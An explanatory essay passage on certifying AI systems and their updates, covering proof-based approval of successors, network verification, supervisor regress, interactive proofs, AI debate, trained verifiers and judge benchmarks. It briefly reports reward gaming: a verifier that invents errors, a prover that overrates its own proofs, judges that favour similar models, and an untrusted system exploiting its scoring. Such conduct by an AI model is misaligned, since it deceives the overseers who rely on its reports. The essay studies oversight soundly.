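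Critch applied the theorem to programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. His program FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if the limit is large enough, although it may seem that neither can cooperate until the other does. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so the theorem applies and both find the proof. Critch writes that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong without hints.

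Löb's theorem helps FairBot because proving the statement makes it true, but proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

Critch's argument depends on how many symbols T needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. He thought it reasonable to expect this number to grow in proportion to the length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) restates the theorem for one specific version of Peano arithmetic and proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The proof of this bound was checked in Lean and takes up 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

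The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than k, whose lengths grow like a power of log k. However, (log₂ k)^16 is smaller than k only once k passes about 3 × 10^32, which is more symbols than any computer could store. The real threshold may be far lower, but this bound doesn't show that.

Neither paper applies the theorem to successors, but if the successor acts only on T-proofs of at most k symbols, step 3 becomes "if T proves Safe(b) in at most k symbols, then Safe(b) is true".

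If k is a specific number, T can prove this. For any one action, either there is a T-proof of Safe(b) within k symbols, so T proves Safe(b), or there isn't, and T can confirm that by checking every string of up to k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the record of a failed search may itself be longer than k. The partial definitions of truth that Pudlák used for bounded consistency give a shorter proof that covers all actions at once, and its length is polynomial in k.

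If the parent instead looks for one proof that covers successors with every possible limit, the obstacle returns, because by Critch's theorem T would then prove Safe(b) for every action b, including harmful ones.

A fixed limit on proof length makes approval possible, but the proof required gets longer as the limit grows. If T can quickly prove that an action is harmful, then approving the successor implies that T has no short proof that the action is safe, and therefore no short contradiction. Friedman's lower bound on the length of proofs of bounded consistency then also applies to the proof of approval.

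If the approval is longer than the successor's limit, the limits have to shrink from one generation to the next. If it takes ten times as many symbols as that limit, a parent limited to a trillion symbols could approve a successor limited to 100 billion, and after eleven handovers the limit would be ten symbols. If approving a successor limited to k symbols takes k² symbols, the limits fall from a trillion to a million, then to a thousand, then to about 32. The known bounds leave open whether a parent could approve a successor with the same limit without exceeding that limit.

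### Modification rules that no algorithm can predict

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent that must prove its successor safe. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether any algorithm, inside or outside the system, can tell in advance if a property will survive the next self-modification. He models self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its successor, and makes these assumptions:

- Programs are unrestricted, with no limit on their inputs, memory or running time.
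- The rule always produces a successor, and what the successor does depends only on what the old program does, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never answers lacks the property, and so does its successor.
- At least one program that has the property has a successor that lacks it.

He calls a rule that meets the last two conditions disruptive. For any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor agree, meaning that both have the property or both lack it. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether they agree depends only on what the old program computes, and some programs agree with their successors while others don't.

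In his example, the property is "answers every input". The successor gives the old program's answer to input 0 and never answers any other input. A program that returns its input has the property, and its successor lacks it, so the rule is disruptive. No successor has the property, so a program and its successor agree on it exactly when the original program lacks it, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

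Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the successor has the property, even when we know that the current program has it. His example contradicts this, because in it the successor of a program with the property never has the property. The undecidability comes entirely from programs whose present status is unknown, whereas an approver normally starts with a certified system.

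His conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, suppose the successor takes the old program's answer to input 0, treats it as the number of some program, and runs that program with that same number as input. The successor answers as the old program did only if that run stops. If the old program answers every input, its successor does too exactly when the run stops, and deciding whether it stops is the halting problem.

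Such a rule has to be able to run arbitrary programs without a time limit. A certificate can persist even while a system keeps changing. For example, a rule that adds 1 to every answer changes the program at every step but always preserves the property "answers every input". Gumbau Mezquita's statement that only a system that has stopped changing can have a persistent certificate is therefore too strong as a general claim. He accepts that restricting the rule can avoid his theorem, but this reduces some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

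### Verifying an updated network

None of this limits the approval of an ordinary network update. Developers may retrain a network, prune it by removing neurons or connections, or quantise it by storing its weights with fewer digits. The result is still a fixed list of numbers, which a verifier can check from scratch. For the ACAS Xu networks, running all 186 standard problems on one machine would take just under six hours if each used the competition's full limit of 116 seconds.

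For networks that take longer, it helps to reuse the old proof. Sometimes the old certificate still works as it stands. Suppose further training changes the toy network's first term to ReLU(1.3 x1 + x2). The Marabou-style certificate for y ≤ 2.5 has three leaves, and the checker accepts each one if a certain largest value is below zero. The table shows what happens when it uses the old splits and multipliers with the new weight, and with the weight of 1.6 from the earlier example:

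| Leaf | Weight 1 (original) | Weight 1.3 | Weight 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

With a weight of 1.3, the old certificate proves the claim for the new network without any search. With a weight of 1.6, two leaves fail because the claim is now false, since y reaches 2.6. In a larger network, a leaf may fail only because the multipliers no longer fit, and the verifier can resume its search from that leaf.

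Incremental verification reuses results from a network with the same structure and similar weights. One method, from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), keeps the old branch-and-bound tree. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the old tree helps the verifier decide which cases to split for the new network. The original proof for the toy network used five bounds, two of which were too loose to settle anything. A verifier that goes straight to the three final cases skips those two. A tree with n final cases has n − 1 unsettled ones above them, so skipping these saves at most about half of the bound calculations. Saving more requires a better tree, such as one that leaves out splits that barely tightened the bounds.

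*MUC-G4* (2025) handles quantised and pruned networks, guided by minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are the smallest sets of conditions that contradict each other. In the toy network, the contradiction for z1 ≤ 0 doesn't involve the first ReLU's weights, so it still holds after any change to them. Pruning makes reuse harder than quantisation does, because removing neurons changes how the remaining parts of the network relate, and the old order of splits may no longer suit the pruned network.

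**Bounding the difference** between the two networks can make a new proof of the property unnecessary. A ReLU never magnifies a difference between two inputs. Changing the weight from 1 to 1.3 changes the first ReLU's input by at most 0.3 on the square, so y changes by at most 0.3. The old proof gave y ≤ 2, so the new network satisfies y ≤ 2.3. The calculation has to handle both networks together, because separate interval bounds put the old y between 0 and 4 and the new one between 0 and 4.3, which allows a difference of up to 4.3. In deep networks the difference can grow at every layer, so this works best for small changes such as mild quantisation.

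### How much proof reuse saves

Reusing proofs adds overhead, and the most careful recent measurements concern many questions about one unchanged network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) study templates, which are boxes of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the final answer is right. For a new question, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer and can stop if they fit inside the template.

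If the template sits after layer k of L equally demanding layers, and a share ρ of the questions fit, the saving is

ρ × (L − k)/L

of the total work, minus the cost of making the templates and comparing bounds with them. Take seven layers, a template after the third, and costs equal to 10% of the original work. If 60% of questions fit, verification runs about 1.3 times as fast. If only 10% fit, it is about 4% slower than without templates.

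The share that fits depends heavily on how developers trained the network. A template has to include every ReLU that is unstable in any question it covers. If different questions make different ReLUs unstable, a template wide enough for all of them is usually too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of questions, then chooses where to put templates, if anywhere. On properties that let an attacker change a few pixels arbitrarily, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method and saved seven hours in total. Because the previous method also relied on reuse, these figures don't show how much time reuse saves compared with starting afresh.

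*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also keeps the network fixed. It records combinations of ReLU signs that the verifier has ruled out, so that the verifier can skip them in later, closely related questions. After an update, the verifier would have to prove each of those conflicts again. A template, however, depends only on the layers after it, so it remains valid if an update changes only earlier layers, although it may cover fewer questions.

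### Choices for whoever approves updates

The safest policy is to hold back each new version until it has its own certificate. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as halting the system after every modification, which sacrifices availability. With an ordinary network, the old version can usually keep running during the check, so the check only delays the update. But if the update fixes a dangerous fault, the old version should not keep running, and a fallback controller has to take over.

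An approver who expects many updates can restrict the permitted changes and prove once that all of them are safe. If only the toy network's first weight w may change, and w is at least 0, the largest possible y is the greater of 2 and 1 + w. One proof therefore covers every w from 0 to 1.5, and approving an update only requires checking that w is in that range. Any update outside it needs a new proof.

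A more flexible restriction lets updates change the network freely but not the procedure that installs them. The procedure installs a new network only if a fixed checker accepts its certificate for y ≤ 2.5. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the checker accepts only sums of inequalities and a few simple rules, and an ordinary theory can prove those sound. One soundness proof then covers any number of updates. But the procedure cannot approve a better checker or a different property, so people have to make those changes.

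The remaining choice is to run the new version before its certificate is ready. The uncertified period lasts at least as long as verification takes. With six hours of checking and one update a week, the system would run without a certificate about 4% of the time. With an update every four hours, no version would be certified before the next one replaced it. Running uncertified may be acceptable if something else limits the harm in the meantime. For the property y ≤ 2.5, one line of code that replaces any larger output with 2.5 is enough. Local robustness has no simple substitute like this, because a single output doesn't show whether a slightly different picture would have produced another answer.

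## Using a checker as complex as the system it checks

A small fixed checker can approve any number of updates if each one comes with a certificate for a property like y ≤ 2.5. Nobody knows how to write a certificate for "this medical advice is sound" or "this research plan is worth funding". For claims like these, developers often propose using a second AI system to judge the first, which leaves open how to check the second.

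### The regress of supervisors

This worry is older than AI. According to Yampolskiy, several writers on mathematical proof noticed that if a checker can make mistakes, someone has to check the checker, and so on. The chain typically ends with one human, whose own reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that extra checkers raise the probability that a proof is correct but never bring it to 100%.

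Gumbau Mezquita turns the worry into a theorem about a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below:

1. To audit everything a general system might do, a supervisor must be able to represent all of that behaviour. It must therefore be general too, meaning that it can carry out any computation.
2. The supervisor also modifies itself, under a rule that can turn a working supervisor into a faulty one.
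3. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a supervisor will still work after its next modification.
4. A further supervisor has the same problem, so every finite tower has an uncertified top.

He applies this to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. In his view, no overseer can be both simple enough to verify and powerful enough to notice violations.

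Step 1 is weak because it assumes that a supervisor must represent the system's whole behaviour. The checker for the toy network's certificate never runs the network, yet it confirms a claim about every input in the square. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor sees only a finite window of behaviour, but that is not true of a checker that reads the weights. He also accepts that a checker stays fast if the AI system has to attach a proof to each action. He objects that the system could not then take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That restriction would make the system less useful, but it would not make it less safe.

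Being general would not make a supervisor impossible to verify either, because step 3 still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the correctness proof for the proof checker con-leche.

Step 2 is only an assumption. A checker does not need to rewrite itself, and its owners can freeze it. Gumbau Mezquita's own results allow a lasting certificate for a system that has stopped changing, so a tower with a frozen proof checker above a self-improving system needs no further checker. People still have to trust the checker's logic, compiler and hardware, but that list does not grow as the system below improves.

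The regress is a more serious problem when there is no certificate to check. If judging a research plan requires understanding it as well as its author does, the judge must be about as capable as the author, and the judge's verdict is no easier to confirm than the plan. How serious the regress is overall therefore depends largely on how many tasks are easier to check than to do.

### Checking a matrix product

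In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that needs no certificate at all. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the product C. The usual method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check works as follows:

1. After receiving C, pick a list r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
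3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n². A correct C always passes. As an example of an incorrect C, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the computer reports 51 instead of 50.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
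| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The check catches the error for two of the four lists, and it catches any wrong product for at least half of the possible lists. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is d × rj plus terms that do not involve rj. Changing rj from 0 to 1 changes this number by d, so at most one of the two values of rj can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most ½, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^−k.

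With n = 10,000, the multiplication takes a trillion steps. Thirty rounds of checking take about 9 billion, less than 1% as many, and a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing them all. The other computer must not know r in advance, or it could choose errors that cancel. The arithmetic also has to be exact, since rounding could make a correct product fail.

Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications. In Slalom (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had a secure part of a processor pass them to a faster, untrusted graphics card and check the results with Freivalds' method. They converted the networks to whole numbers to avoid rounding. On networks including VGG16, this was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the secure part. The check confirms that the graphics card ran the network correctly, but the network's answer may still be wrong.

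### Checking by asking questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of such checks in 1989. Their program checker receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. It almost always accepts if P is right on every input, and almost always rejects if P's answer on x is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed, so acceptance is evidence only about P's answer on x. The checker must also take less time than any program for the task, not counting the time spent running P, so it cannot simply solve the problem again.

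One example is deciding whether two road maps with different town names would be identical after renaming the towns. Suppose P answers no. The checker secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles its town names, and asks P whether the result matches the first map. If the maps really differ, a correct P always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from the names, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so P can only guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. If P instead answers yes, the checker uses further questions to work out which towns correspond, then compares the roads directly.

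Blum and Kannan assume that P is an ordinary program whose answers do not depend on earlier questions. **Interactive proofs**, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, drop that assumption. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers. The verifier must be very unlikely to accept a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

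The main technique is easiest to see in a tiny case. The prover claims that three of the four combinations of x1 and x2 make "x1 or x2" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the statement becomes

g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2,

and the claim is that the four values of g add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up over x2 and sends the formula p(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1. The verifier confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
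2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify p(5) = 6. The prover sends q(Y) = g(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y, and the verifier confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates g(5, 7) = −23 without help. This equals q(7), so it accepts.

To claim a total of 4 instead, the prover would have to send a false formula, such as 2X + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks one of a million numbers at random, the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value there. The prover must then defend another false claim, and at the end the verifier itself calculates g.

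Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds one round. For a 3-SAT puzzle with 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds to confirm that none of the 10^30 combinations is a solution. The formulas are longer than those for straight lines but still manageable. Verifying a ReLU network is a problem of the same kind, so a verifier could also confirm a true property whose certificate would be too long to store. But the prover may have to go through all the combinations. Anyone who reviews a recording of the exchange must also trust that the questions were random, whereas anyone can recheck a certificate.

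Interactive proofs contradict Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a weak overseer must miss violations, at least for statements with a precise mathematical meaning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds on the same theory to show that if two AI systems argue opposite sides as well as possible, a judge with polynomial time can in principle settle any question in PSPACE. The result assumes that the judge correctly evaluates the last step of the argument, which is much harder to ensure for medical advice than for a formula.

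### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is right. They call it a self-proving model. Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and the proof is the pair −2 and 3, because

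−2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides the sum, which equals 12, so none can be larger than 12. A model that answered 6 could not produce a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
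| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for new accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show the steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier never accepts a wrong answer on any input, regardless of how the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model proves its answer, which is measured as an average over the inputs tested. The last model fails to do so about 4% of the time. The method extends to any task with a suitable verifier if the model can learn to produce the proofs.

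### Language models that check their own answers

Most questions that people ask a language model have no such verifier, so the model itself is often the only checker available. Early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and then answer again:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
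|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Reviewing made every score worse. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics questions rose to 84.3%.

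Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's checking of its own answers with checking by a simple program. The task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 succeeded on 16% of the graphs at the first attempt. When it also criticised its own attempts, success fell to 2%, partly because it rejected correct colourings. When the program did the checking and GPT-4 tried again after each failure, success rose to nearly 40%.

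Training can largely remove this weakness. Kumar and colleagues (2024) rewarded a version of Google's Gemini for improving its answers at a second attempt. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, a second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The rewards depended on known correct answers, so the training still needed an outside source of truth.

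### A trained verifier for written proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, extends this to mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, where comparing final answers is not enough. DeepSeek collected about 17,500 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them as 0, ½ or 1. It then trained a verifier to list each proof's errors and predict the expert's score.

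A verifier rewarded only for giving the right score can earn that reward on a flawed proof by reporting errors that aren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real. When the meta-verifier's judgments were added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. The improvement is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier also graded the reports' quality.

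This arrangement puts supervisors over supervisors, but the job gets easier at each level. Confirming that a reported error is real takes less work than finding one, just as running a network on a counterexample takes less work than searching for it. The whole arrangement depends on the experts' scores, although in the last two rounds of training DeepSeek replaced new expert scores with majority votes among many runs of the models.

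DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the model that writes proofs. When this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find a flaw, so DeepSeek added a reward for honest self-assessment. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

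These scores show that a trained verifier can guide a search very well, but they do not measure how often it accepts a false proof. If each check had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing a flawed proof, it would be practically impossible for that proof to pass all 64. But if the verifier is bad at detecting a certain kind of flaw, it may miss that flaw all 64 times. Lean's kernel, which accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, never has to judge whether a step is convincing.

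### Errors that models share

A second model may notice errors that the first one misses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 models judge solutions on nine sets of questions, and estimated how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept generating solutions until the judge accepted one. Judges helped most when they came from a different model family than the solver. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, made models less useful for judging their own work but more useful for judging other families' work. Mathematics and logic were the easiest subjects to check.

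A judge's usefulness also depends on how strong the solver is. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which tested 15 models on 12 sets of questions, found that errors by weak models are easier to detect than errors by strong ones. A judge that performs well on one solver may therefore do worse on a stronger successor.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges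 favour models similar to themselves.

A judge accepts more wrong answers when its errors overlap with the solver's. Suppose that a solver and a judge are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and that the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, about 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose that the judge is also wrong on half of the questions that the solver gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same answer 60% of the time. About 3.4% of accepted answers are then wrong, over eight times as many, although both models are as accurate as before. A certifier who wants to use one model to check another should therefore measure how often the judge accepts the solver's actual mistakes, because the judge's own accuracy is a poor guide to this rate.

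### Judging research proposals

Research on AI safety is a natural test case, because several companies hope to have AI systems do much of it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that automated researchers will apply a flawed method on a larger scale if they cannot recognise it before starting work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the better of two safety research proposals.

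Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

The experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They most often disagreed because they had different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views on what makes a proposal valuable, but in 17% of cases someone had misread the text. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers made after the discussions and called strongly confident. The benchmark uses only these judgments, and only for pairs of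 proposals that the researcher scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would match the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, and the best was Anthropic's Fable 5. With less time to reason, Fable 5 scored 48%.

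Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score that high about 4% of the time, so at least one of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. The models' results are not independent, and Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning suggests some real ability, but a new set of pairs could easily give a different ranking.

The models had difficulty partly because they often judged proposals by how well they answered the original question, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a score of about 23% on the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated confidence by up to 25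 points.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objects that neither the experts nor the models had a fair chance. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More time might improve both. The comparison is also limited because the "right" answer is one confident researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

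More capable models are not necessarily better at this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at carrying out tasks on their own. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

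Results are very different when an experiment supplies the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, each with a measurable score. The model designed experiments, a separate AI system carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human expert on each task at about a thirtieth of the cost and with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A poor idea does limited damage in this setting because the experiment shows that it scores badly.

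frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, therefore suggests giving AI systems safety tasks that have a numerical, easily verified result, such as making a model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Developers could do this even with systems they do not trust, since anyone can measure the result. People would still have to choose what to measure, and some questions resist measurement, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. An untrusted system could also exploit flaws in the measurement, so the scoring program belongs in the trusted base.

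### Checking whether rules are consistent

Developers give many language models written principles to follow. Before asking whether an answer obeys them, we might ask whether the principles fit together. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, gives an example with three terms, each of which has two possible meanings:

| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
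|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

Two constraints link the principles. If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean never recording conversations, because a good response may depend on what the user said earlier. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints, so the principles are consistent.

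With n terms there are 2^n combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. The proof represents each variable in a 3-SAT formula as an ambiguous term and each clause as a constraint on three terms. Young calls the problem semantic self-verification because it involves deciding whether a statement correctly claims that its own terms have a consistent interpretation. The self-reference does not add to the difficulty, since an outside checker would have to solve the same problem, and Gödel's second theorem is irrelevant to that problem.

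Each constraint in the example links only two terms, and a standard algorithm solves such puzzles quickly, even with thousands of terms. The hardness result requires constraints that link at least three terms.

Young draws a practical conclusion from the theorem: a system that responds quickly to a complex set of rules cannot have checked them completely. This does not follow, for several reasons:

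- **Small puzzles take little time.** With 20 terms and 100 constraints, trying every combination takes about 100 million steps, a fraction of a second for a computer. With 60 terms, trying a billion combinations per second would take 36 years, but SAT solvers routinely handle much larger puzzles without trying every combination. The theorem concerns the worst case.
- **The search can happen in advance.** Developers usually fix the principles before anyone uses the system. They could spend a week looking for a consistent interpretation and store it.
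- **A consistent interpretation is easy to check.** As Young's own proof shows, one pass through the constraints is enough. A system that quickly answers "consistent" and supplies the interpretation has given a complete proof.

If P ≠ NP, no system that always finishes in polynomial time can decide every such puzzle correctly. Response time does not show which puzzles a system gets wrong, so it is better to ask for evidence with each answer. The evidence for "consistent" is an interpretation that works, and the evidence for "inconsistent" is a proof that no interpretation does. That proof may be short if two rules clash directly, but it could be extremely long.

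Young replies that attackers look for worst cases. But attackers usually control the prompt, not the developer's principles. If a prompt introduces a difficult set of ambiguous terms, the system can set a time limit. If time runs out, it can return "unknown", as a network verifier does, and ask a person.

Young's advice on writing rules is useful whatever one thinks of the response-time test. Principles should overlap as little as possible and preferably take the form "if these conditions hold, then this term has this meaning". A program can check such rules by starting from known facts and applying each rule when its conditions are met, without searching through combinations.

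Consistency also does not show that a system has chosen the interpretation its developers intended. The five valid interpretations in the example differ on whether the system may record conversations. Young conjectures that it is harder still to decide whether all valid interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. Two conflicting interpretations are enough to prove that they disagree. A program can check each one in a single pass, and the developer can see from the conflict which term needs a clearer definition.
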